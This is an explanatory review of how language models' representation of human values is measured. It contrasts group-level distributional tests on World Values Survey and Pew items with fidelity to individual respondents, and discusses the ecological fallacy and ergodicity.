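# Measuring how well language models represent the values of individuals, not just groups

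## What it means for a model to represent someone's values

Researchers usually test how well a large language model represents human values with a group-level test. They ask the model survey questions and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of answers in a country or demographic group. A model can pass such a test and still be wrong about the values of most people in the group.

In 2017, the World Values Survey, an international survey of what people believe and want, asked 2,596 people in the United States how important religion was in their lives. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, reports that 33.1% said very important, 23.7% rather important, 22.7% not very important and 19.9% not at all important. These percentages are unweighted, and a few people gave no answer. A model that assigned the four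 answers to people at random in these proportions would match the distribution for the whole sample. But it would match an individual's own answer only about 26% of the time on average, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. If the answers were reduced to whether religion is important to the person or not, the model would be right about half the time, which is also about what guessing would achieve.

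The same procedure would be far more accurate in Morocco, where 1,068 of 1,200 respondents answered "very important", according to IHSN. It would pick the right option for about 80% of people there, simply because so many of them agree.

Real models show a similar gap. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on 16 questions from the World Values Survey. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a real respondent's age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country, and asked it for the probability of each answer. Taken together, its answers came close to the human distribution, with a mean distance of 0.037 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). But the answer it rated most probable matched the person's actual answer only 27.7% of the time. A lookup table that returned the most common answer among people with the same demographics was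 right 38.8% of the time.

### How surveys measure values

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the World Values Survey in 1981, and national teams have since run it in more than 120 societies. The seventh wave, the latest complete one, ran from 2017 to 2022 and surveyed adults living in private households, mostly through face-to-face interviews. Most countries with more than two million people aimed for an effective sample of at least 1,200, and large, diverse countries aimed for 1,500. An eighth wave began in January 2024. The Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* gives 2026 as its planned end, but *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, now puts completion at the end of 2028.

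The master questionnaire of the World Values Survey groups its items, which are questions with fixed answer options, under 13 topics, such as economic values, migration, religion and ethical norms. On some items, people rate how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are in their lives. On others, they pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home, name groups they would not want as neighbours, or place themselves on a scale from 1 to 10. Interviewers must read every question in order and exactly as printed, so that differences in the answers come from the people, not the wording.

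Not all of these items measure values in the strict sense. In *Basic Human Values*, Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. An attitude is narrower because it concerns a particular action, object or situation. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) gives two reasons for caution about inferring values from attitude items. First, answers change with circumstances. One well-known short scale sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists", who put self-expression first. Replacing the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changes the number of materialists, and whether the number rises or falls depends on whether people are worried about inflation or unemployment at the time. Second,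 the same opinion can rest on different values. A person who ranks free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. A model could therefore predict that person's answer correctly but be wrong about the value behind it.

Schwartz's own theory has ten basic values:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
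- stimulation: novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure
- achievement: success by social standards
- power: control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules
- tradition: respect for inherited customs and religion
- benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

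The theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who seeks novelty will tend to undermine old customs. Samples from 67 nations fit this arrangement. People differ a good deal in which values they put first, but the pattern of conflict seems to be much the same everywhere.

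The Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz developed to measure the ten values, never mentions values. Each item briefly describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things (power) or someone who likes to do things in an original way (self-direction). Respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Some people give high ratings to nearly every portrait and others hardly ever do. Schwartz regards this as a habit of using the scale and corrects for it, for instance by subtracting each person's average rating across all the portraits. The corrected scores show the order of a person's priorities. On this view, a model that represents someone's values has to get that order right, because the trade-offs between values guide what people do.

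*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares versions of the questionnaire with 21, 40 and 57 portraits. The European Social Survey uses the shortest, which takes most people under five minutes but is less precise. Internal reliability, the degree to which items meant to measure the same value agree with one another, averages .57 across the ten values in the 21-item version and .77 in the 57-item version. Part of any mismatch between a model and a person on the short form will therefore come from the questionnaire.

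### Default answers, persona prompts and activations

"Value representation" covers whatever a model's answers or internal activations express about the values of a person or group, so the claim that a model represents someone's values can mean three different things.

A researcher can get a model's default answer by giving it the religion item without saying whom to answer as. That answer may resemble Americans' answers more than Moroccans', but the researcher learns very little from this about how well the model can predict either group's answers.

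A researcher can also add a persona prompt, a text that tells the model whom to answer as. The prompt may be a few demographic labels or a long personal record. The model then acts as a simulated respondent, and its answers show how it represents that group or person. This representation can be accurate even when the model's default answers are far from that group's or person's views. A model that calls religion unimportant by default may still predict correctly that a devout woman in Rabat would call it very important. The question of how well a model represents individuals arises mainly with persona prompts, because a default answer is not about anyone in particular.

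The third possibility is that a model represents a person's values in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A researcher can record these while the model reads about a person, then train a linear probe, a simple regression or classifier, to recover that person's values from them. If this works, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when it answers. Activations are worth examining partly because answers can be fragile. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) notes that changes in wording can shift a model's survey answers without shifting people's answers in the same way.

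### Item mean, distribution, individual

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) distinguish three levels of fidelity between a model's predictions and people's answers. Item-mean fidelity requires the model's average prediction for an item to equal the average human answer, called the item mean. Distributional fidelity requires the predictions to have the same spread and shape around that mean as the human answers. Individual fidelity also requires the model to correctly predict each person's deviation, which is that person's answer minus the item mean.

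An invented example with five people and one portrait shows the difference. Answers range from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eva | Mean | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |

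All three models match the item mean. Model B also matches the distribution exactly because it uses the same five answers, but it assigns most of them to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues point out that one can always produce this failure deliberately by shuffling good predictions among the respondents, which preserves the mean and the spread but destroys individual fidelity. Model C misses the distribution because its predictions are not extreme enough, yet it is the only one of the three that tells the five people apart. It is therefore best to treat individual fidelity as a matter of degree and to report the spread separately.

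In the last column, Model A, which gives everyone the same answer, has a smaller average error than Model B. A low average error is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about particular people. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 tested the item mean and nothing higher, and 11 tested the distribution. Only 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and all 6 used averaged measures of error or agreement, on which a constant prediction can also score well.

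Other researchers use slightly different categories. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adds structural fidelity, which is whether predictors relate to answers in the model as they do among people. An example is whether religion matters more to the old than to the young, and by how much. *Population Fidelity* (2026) focuses on subgroups, the level between a country and a person. It describes three hypothetical models that all reproduce a survey's overall distribution exactly. One gives every subgroup the same answers, another exaggerates the differences between subgroups, and the third gets the size of the differences right but assigns them to the wrong subgroups.

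### Correlation, share of variance and test-retest reliability

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one in which both lists rise together. In the table, Model B's predictions have a correlation of 0 with the five people's answers, and Model C's have a correlation of .95. Model A's correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary. Correlation does not measure how far predictions are from the answers, so predictions that are all one box too high can still correlate perfectly.

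The share of variance is how much of the difference between people some piece of information accounts for. If four people answer 6, 4, 4 and 2, the mean is 4 and the squared distances from it add up to 8. If the first two people live in villages and the others in a city, replacing each answer with its group's average gives 5, 5, 3 and 3, and the squared distances add up to 4. Place of residence therefore accounts for half the variance. In real surveys the share is often far smaller. Chen and colleagues find that political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks. When the information is itself a number, squaring its correlation with the answers gives the share that a straight line can explain. Schwartz reports a correlation of .48 between religiosity and tradition values among 200 people in Israel. Squared, that is 23%, so even a fairly strong correlation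 leaves more than three quarters of the variance unexplained.

People also answer the same items differently on different occasions. Test-retest reliability is how closely the same people's answers agree when they get the same items twice. If Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva first tick 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and some weeks later tick 5, 6, 4, 2 and 3, four of them have moved by one box and the correlation between the two occasions is .8. In two studies of students, with gaps of two and six weeks, Schwartz found retest correlations between .62 and .88 for the ten values. Ahn and colleagues used single items, many of them not about values, with a typical gap of four weeks, and found .612 after subtracting the item means. Single items should give a lower figure, because a score built from several items evens out some of the random error in each.

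Under the usual assumptions, the correlation between the two answers equals the stable share of the variance without being squared, because both answers contain whatever is stable in the person and each adds its own noise. If 61% of the variance in people's deviations is stable, no prediction can explain more than 61%, so a fair evaluation compares a model with that figure rather than with 100%.

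### Where the question came from

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, October 2024) argues that comparing models with demographic groups, even fairly fine ones, misses the variation between individuals. This line of work starts from that objection. Jiang and colleagues wrote that earlier evaluations, including ones led by Shibani Santurkar and Esin Durmus, "still rely on group-level distributional inferences". They argued that sorting people into groups in advance also invites stereotypes. To start from the individual instead, they rewrote 253 items of the World Values Survey as first-person statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". They then gave models some of a real respondent's statements and had them predict others, which the models did with 55% to 65% accuracy.

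Several kinds of work depend on how well a model represents an individual's values. An assistant that adapts to its user, whether it recommends films or offers support in a mental health crisis, has to fit that user and not the average person of the same age and country. Pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, has the same requirement, because a system that serves each group's typical member will fail everyone who is atypical. Social scientists, marketers and policy analysts also use simulated respondents in place of human ones, and their needs vary with the question they are studying. Ahn and colleagues point out that estimating a population average requires only the item mean, while studying how opinion is spread also requires the distribution. Anyone who uses a model to stand in for a specific person needs individual fidelity. Achieving it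 would also carry dangers, and Jiang and colleagues name the loss of privacy and the manipulation of people's political views among them.

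## How group-level tests compare a model with a population

The group-level tests that Jiang and colleagues objected to all follow much the same procedure. Researchers choose survey items, put them to a model with or without a group label, and obtain the model's distribution over the answer options. They then measure its distance from the human distribution for each item and average the distances. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of this work with OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 items from polls by the US-based Pew Research Center. Later studies differ at every step, and some of these differences change the result considerably.

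### Items and prompts

A test's results apply only to the questions it includes. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) kept 101 questions from the World Values Survey and dropped those about national party systems, the respondent's neighbourhood or the respondent's own health, which make little sense when a model answers as itself. Comparing countries reduces the pool further, because not every country asks every question. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) started with 257 multiple-choice questions, of which 161 were shared by all 59 of its countries.

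Santurkar and colleagues collected default answers, with no label in the prompt, and also tried three persona prompts. These gave the label as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as part of a short free-text biography, or in an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat.

The wording of a prompt can change how closely a model's answers match a population's. Wedgwood and colleagues told models that the user came from a certain country, asked them to answer as if they came from that country themselves, or asked them to predict how someone from there would answer. GPT-5.4 came closest to the human answers when asked for a prediction. Its average distance from them, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27, compared with 0.31 when it answered as if from the country and 0.34 when it was told only where the user came from. Two of the other three models also did best when asked for a prediction,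 but the wording made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### From answers to a distribution

A survey yields a distribution of answers because many people take it, but researchers have to get a model's distribution in some other way. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities that a model assigns to each option letter as the next token (a small piece of text), excluded refusals, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Others ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, or ask it to state the percentages.

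*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that some evaluations use only the model's most probable answer or a single sampled one, and that many do not specify their sampling method. One answer cannot show the spread of opinion, so such a test can at best identify the middle of a group's opinions.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose that 40% of a population call religion very important and 20% choose each of the other three answers. Two invented models both put too little weight on "very important":

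| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | | |
| Model D | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Model E | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate it, which is to add up the shares from the first option onwards in each distribution, then sum the differences between the running totals. These totals are 40, 60, 80 and 100% for the people and 20, 40, 60 and 100% for Model E. The differences add up to 60 percentage points, or 0.6. Dividing by 3, the largest possible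 number of steps, gives 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Model D, the same 20% of answers move only one step, so the distance is a third as large.

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. One first averages the two distributions option by option, which gives 30, 30, 20 and 20% for Model D and the people. To measure how far each distribution is from that average, one multiplies each share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the average share, then sums over the options. For the people this is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3), or about 0.049; the last two options add nothing because their shares match the average. Model D's figure is the same. The mean of the two figures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root, 0.22, is the distance. Model E gets the same score, although it shifts a fifth of the population from one end of the scale to the other.

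Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. For items whose options have no order, such as a choice between national goals, the measure should ignore order. Wedgwood and colleagues use total variation for these items, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the model to match the population (0.20 for both models in the table).

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers report similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would give Model D 0.78, and others as 1 minus the divergence, which would give it 0.95. Comparing a single answer with a whole distribution causes a bigger problem. For the human answers in the table, the single answer with the lowest Wasserstein distance is the median, "rather important", and its distance is still 0.33. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, so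 much of the distance they report comes from the format of the test. Their comparison between wordings is more informative than the distances.

### Averaging over items

A plain average gives the most weight to the topics the survey asks about most often. Jian and colleagues therefore average within each of 11 topics, then across topics, and finally across the demographic groups in a country.

The average means little without something to compare it with. Santurkar and colleagues compared it with the distances between human groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used simple predictions made from the human data alone. The study asked models how many packets of instant noodles people would buy under 12 promotions, and the human data came from an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010. Several models came reasonably close to the average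 quantities. But predicting the pooled distribution of all the human answers for every promotion came closer to the human distributions than any model did. The mean Wasserstein distance was 0.64 packets for that prediction and 1.47 for the best model.

### OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and WorldValuesBench

Santurkar and colleagues used OpinionQA to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it. Each group was closer to the overall public than any of the models was. On most topics, the models' default answers agreed with the public's about as well as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. The model text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single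 option, even on questions that divided people.

Adding a group label to the prompt helped only modestly, even though Santurkar and colleagues scored each model using whichever of the three prompt forms worked best on each item. Most models moved closer to the group in the prompt, but they still matched some groups better than others.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those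 of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond did, on average, make them most similar to that country's answers, but the model could overcorrect by a wide margin. For example, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond.

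Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that a country average leaves out the variation within the country. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) turned the seventh wave of the World Values Survey into more than 20 million examples, each pairing one participant's demographic attributes and a question with that participant's answer. These data could support comparisons at the individual level, but the paper's own test compared groups. It used 36 questions and 46 groups defined by continent, education and urban or rural residence, drew five participants per group for each question, and compared the pooled human answers with the pooled model answers, which discards the link between a person and an answer.

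GPT-3.5 Turbo came within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 on 75% of the questions, and the much smaller Alpaca on 11.1%. That threshold is lenient. Model E in the table has a distance of exactly 0.2, even though it doubles the share of people for whom religion is not at all important. At a threshold of 0.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on only a third of the questions.

### Describing a group is easier than simulating it

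Some of the mismatch in these early results came from the method of measurement. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first tested a case where the correct distribution was known. They told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, but the model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or gave the probabilities in words.

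The same happened with opinions when Meister and colleagues tested five models on items from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and on a new set of questions about which books people would like to read. GPT-4's stated percentages had an average total variation of 0.23 from the human distribution, compared with 0.28 for its sequences of 30 answers and 0.55 for its token probabilities. Guessing that every option was equally popular would have scored 0.36, so GPT-4's token probabilities were less accurate than a uniform guess, even though the model could state the distribution fairly well. Studies that relied on token probabilities, including those that introduced OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, therefore probably underestimated how well their models could have described a group.

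All five models had larger errors when they simulated answers than when they stated percentages, from 9% larger for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% larger for Claude 3 Opus. Some of the gap is sampling noise, since 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Meister and colleagues advise researchers who need varied answers to ask the model for percentages and draw from them with a separate random sampler. This fixes the spread of answers but assigns them to people at random, as Model B did in the first section.

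Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the same distributions for the US items. The workers' error was 0.25 and GPT-4's was 0.20. The researchers don't consider GPT-4's lower error impressive, because nobody would base a social survey on people's guesses about one another.

### Results from 2026

The most thorough recent comparison is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, from September 2026. Pew had Claude Opus 4.6 answer nearly 300 questions as simulated respondents with extended profiles, then compared the results with three waves of its American Trends Panel from early 2026. The estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. Some of the largest errors were on questions about current events. For example, 46% of the simulated respondents approved of President Trump's performance,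 compared with 34% of real ones.

The spread of simulated answers was wrong even where the overall balance was right. Pew found that 60% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and the simulated figure was 62%. But 11% of real respondents wanted it to be illegal in all cases, and no simulated respondent did. On nearly half of the questions, the simulated respondents left at least one option unused.

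Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in a chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Some views that are common in a group were almost universal among simulated respondents. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 95% of simulated respondents had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real ones. Among Hispanic adults, 97% of simulated respondents were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 43% of real ones.

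These errors seem to conflict with the close match that Chen and colleagues got from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 World Values Survey items, but the two studies used different questions and measures of error. Chen and colleagues also asked for the probability of every answer, while each of Pew's simulated respondents picked one. Given what Meister and colleagues found, that last difference probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has tested this by running both methods on the same items and people.

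Recent models do well at stating how a country would answer familiar items. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus for answer distributions on ten World Values Survey indicators in 40 countries. They used the answers to place each country on a well-known map whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The models' placements were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from the country's latest surveyed position when the prompt named the country, and 0.49 to 0.62 units away when it did not. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

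However, the models' portrayal of a country was out of date. It best matched a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, depending on the model, and adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. The average error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Daryani and colleagues collected whole distributions but reduced each one to an average or a share before placing it on the map, so the result is mostly about item means rather than the spread of opinion within a country.

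In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, naming a country improved the models' answers about religion the most, while trust in institutions and views of democracy remained difficult. The models seem to handle large, familiar differences between countries better than finer ones.

### What the tests are good for

Group-level tests work well for finding out whose opinions a model's default answers resemble, because that question doesn't depend on any particular individual's values. Santurkar and colleagues presented OpinionQA as a way for developers and users to find groups that a model represents badly. They warned against treating a high score as a goal, since a model that matched the US public perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices.

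Group-level tests can also show whether a model works better for some populations than others. Jian and colleagues tested nine older open models and found that they were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries. The model with the highest average accuracy was also among those whose accuracy varied more between countries, which the average alone would not have shown.

A third use is to estimate what share of a population gives each answer. A group-level test suits this use because it does not matter which member of the group gave which answer. How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. An average error of 12 points would ruin an opinion poll, but a researcher who only wants to know whether a draft question is likely to divide people might accept it.

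Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, list other uses that researchers have proposed, including reaching groups that are hard to survey and rating material that would distress human raters. Human data are scarce in such cases, so they suggest two simple checks to run first. The first is whether a model's average rating for people in general falls between its averages for men and women. If those are 2 and 4, the general rating cannot be 5. The second is whether differences between groups appear where experts expect them and nowhere else. They had models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups. The general rating fell between those for men and women on at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. None of the nine models they tested passed the full set of checks.

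## Why matching a group leaves its members undetermined

A group-level test takes two lists of answers to an item, one human and one simulated, and counts how often each option occurs in each list. It ignores which person each answer belongs to. Suppose a model predicts every person's answer correctly, and a researcher then shuffles the predictions, as Ahn and colleagues did with a real model's predictions, so that Ana gets Dev's and Dev gets Eva's. The counts stay the same. The Wasserstein distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance and total variation depend only on the counts, so all three remain at zero, even though the predictions now match individuals only by chance. The same is true of any other score computed from the two distributions, so a better distance measure would not help.

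More detailed group-level tests have the same weakness. Some test how answers to different items are related, for example whether people who value tradition also tend to value conformity. Shuffling whole sets of answers among simulated respondents preserves those relations. Other tests compare subgroups, but shuffling these sets within each subgroup doesn't change the results. If a sample contains 20 women over 65 with the same level of education, there are more than two quintillion ways to assign 20 different sets of predictions to them, and all get the same score.

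A model with a good group-level score may still be right about individuals, but the score can't establish whether it is. How much uncertainty remains depends on how divided the group is.

### How far agreement can vary

On a yes-or-no item, the distributions match perfectly when the same share p of people and of simulated respondents say yes. Suppose each person is paired with the simulated respondent meant to represent them, and both say yes in a share a of the pairs. Then only the person says yes in a share p − a, only the simulated respondent does in another p − a, and both say no in the remaining 1 − 2p + a. The share of pairs that agree is therefore 1 − 2p + 2a.

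Agreement can reach 1 because a can be as large as p. Neither a nor the share of pairs who both say no can be negative, so agreement is at least |2p − 1|. If the pairing is random, a is p² and agreement is p² + (1 − p)². The table gives an example with 100 people, 70 of whom say yes.

| | Both yes | Only the person says yes | Only the model says yes | Both no | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
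| Worst pairing | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40% |
| Random pairing | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58% |
| Perfect pairing | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Model always says yes | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70% |

The first three rows would all get a perfect score on a group-level test. The last row, which answers yes for everyone, misses the distribution by 30 percentage points but matches more people's answers than random pairing does. A constant yes beats random pairing whenever a majority, but not everyone, says yes. If p is the share of people who say yes, the advantage is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which peaks at 12.5 percentage points when 75% say yes.

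Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. If 70% of people say yes and a model predicts yes for 70% of them, its predictions need a correlation of about .29 with people's answers to be as accurate as always predicting yes. At a correlation of .2, the model would be right for only 66% of people. It would score lower than always predicting yes, even though its predictions contain some information about who says yes and who says no. Comparing a model's accuracy with that of the majority answer is therefore not enough to test individual fidelity.

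The bounds are narrow when a group is nearly unanimous. In Morocco, 89% of respondents to the World Values Survey called religion very important, so a model that matched this share would have to be right about whether they gave that answer for at least 78% of them. In the United States, where 33% gave that answer, the minimum is only 34%. Passing a group-level test can therefore guarantee high accuracy for individuals where people hardly differ, but it guarantees very little on divided questions, where knowing the group is least useful for predicting a person's answer.

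### What group membership can explain

Researchers often put a group label in a persona prompt, hoping to make the model more accurate about individuals. How much the label can help depends on how the variance in people's answers divides into a between-group part and a within-group part. Variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean, and it is always the sum of these two parts. The between-group part is the variance that would remain if everyone gave their own group's average answer. The within-group part is the average squared distance between people's answers and their group's average.

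A prediction based only on group membership is the same for everyone in a group, so it cannot capture differences within the group. The best such prediction is the group average, which explains only the share of the variance that lies between groups. If that share is 10%, no prediction from the label alone can have a correlation above √0.10, or about .32, with people's answers. Predicting each group's average would then give a root mean squared error only about 5% smaller than predicting the overall mean for everyone.

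Reproducing the full spread of a group's answers lowers the correlation further. If a simulator has each group's exact distribution and draws each member's answer from it at random, the correlation falls from .32 to .10, because the random part of each draw is unrelated to the person. The simulated answers then account for 1% of the variance instead of 10%. Drawing from stated percentages, which Meister and colleagues recommend for producing varied answers, lowers the correlation in the same way. Researchers who want a realistic population may accept this, but the group average is the best guess about an individual member.

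### Measured shares for human values

Differences between countries account for a fairly small share of the variation in people's values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three data sets that used different measures of values and together covered about 169,000 people. The first covered students and teachers in 67 countries, the second representative samples from 19 European countries, and the third representative World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. In all three, Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and they concluded that culture does not determine a person's values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values seemed good candidates for values shared within a culture but not across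 cultures.

The share differs considerably between topics. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is the between-group variance divided by the total. It used 243 variables from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. A larger version added the European Values Study and covered about 147,000 people in 88 countries, but with fewer variables. Religious values, sexuality, social capital and beliefs about out-groups varied most between countries. Economic values and the qualities people want children to learn varied less.

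The study cites earlier estimates that put culture's share of the variance between 2% and 36%. At those two shares, a prediction based on culture alone could reach correlations of at most .14 and .60, respectively. The study counts anything above 15% as a high degree of clustering. At 15%, the other 85% of the variance would lie between people in the same country, and a prediction based on country alone could reach a correlation of at most .39.

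Morocco and the United States are an extreme case because they differ so much on religion. In a sample with equal numbers of people from each, country accounts for about 33% of the variance in whether people call religion very important, and the rest lies within the countries. Predicting "yes" for every Moroccan and "no" for every American would be right 78% of the time, but it would be wrong about every American who calls religion very important and every Moroccan who doesn't.

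### The ecological fallacy

Researchers also use group data to infer how two characteristics are related in individuals, but the relationship across groups can even run in the opposite direction. Drawing conclusions about individuals from relationships between groups is known as the ecological fallacy. It is usually associated with the sociologist W. S. Robinson, who described it in 1950, though Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea back at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. Kurz adds that the fallacy applies even to the people whose data went into the group figures.

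Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used 1930 US census data on whether people aged ten and over could read and write. About 16% of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with 3% of white Americans. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was .203 across individuals. But the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was .773 across states, and .946 across the census's nine large groups of states.

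The correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate changed sign when it was calculated across places instead of individuals. Across individuals it was .118, meaning that immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States. Across states it was −.526, and across the nine divisions −.619. A likely reason is that immigrants tended to settle in places where literacy was high. Someone who knew only the state figures could have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than the native-born.

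Robinson explained the difference with a table like the one for agreement above. The state figures depend only on its totals, that is, on how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate. The individual correlation depends on how many are both, and many different numbers are compatible with the same totals. He also gave an equation that links the two levels. Rearranged, it reads:

r = η_X η_Y r_between + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_within

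Here r is the correlation across all individuals, r_between is the correlation between group averages, and r_within is the average correlation inside the groups. The squares of η_X and η_Y are the shares of variance in the two characteristics that lie between groups. If countries account for 10% of the variance in each of two values, the correlation between countries has a weight of .10 and the correlation within countries a weight of .90. If the two values correlate at .9 between countries but are uncorrelated within them, the correlation across individuals is only .09. If they instead correlate at −.2 within countries, the correlation across individuals is −.09, opposite in sign to the correlation between countries.

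Language models can make the same error. A model that places countries accurately on a map of values may have learned how values correlate across countries, but that test doesn't show whether it has also learned how they correlate across people. If it uses the country-level correlations to infer a person's view on one topic from their view on another, it will often exaggerate the connection and sometimes reverse it.

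### Differences between people and changes within a person

Data on individuals avoid the ecological fallacy, but most surveys question each person only once. Their correlations therefore describe how people differ from one another, not what happens within one person over time. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) retells Ellen Hamaker's example of typing. Experienced typists are faster and make fewer errors, so speed and errors are negatively correlated across people, but any one typist who speeds up makes more errors.

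The psychologist Peter Molenaar raised this problem in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), using the idea of ergodicity from thermodynamics. In an ergodic process, studying many people once gives the same means, variances and correlations as studying one person many times. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, set out the two conditions for this: the process must be stationary, meaning its statistical properties do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning they are the same for everyone. Even a difference in people's long-run averages violates homogeneity, and people plainly differ in how much they value tradition on average, so values cannot be fully ergodic. This leaves open how closely a particular pattern found across a group matches the pattern within one person.

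Fisher and colleagues measured the mismatch in six samples of people who had reported their moods or symptoms, or had their heart rate recorded, many times. In one sample, 78 people answered questions on their phones four times a day for about 30 days. The average correlation between fear and the avoidance of activities was .46 across people and .23 within them. The two kinds of average were close in four of the nine comparisons across the six samples, but individuals varied so widely in all nine that even an accurate average was a poor guide to many participants. The correlations for individuals were spread 2.1 to 4 times as widely as those for groups, whereas a single process common to everyone should have given similar spreads.

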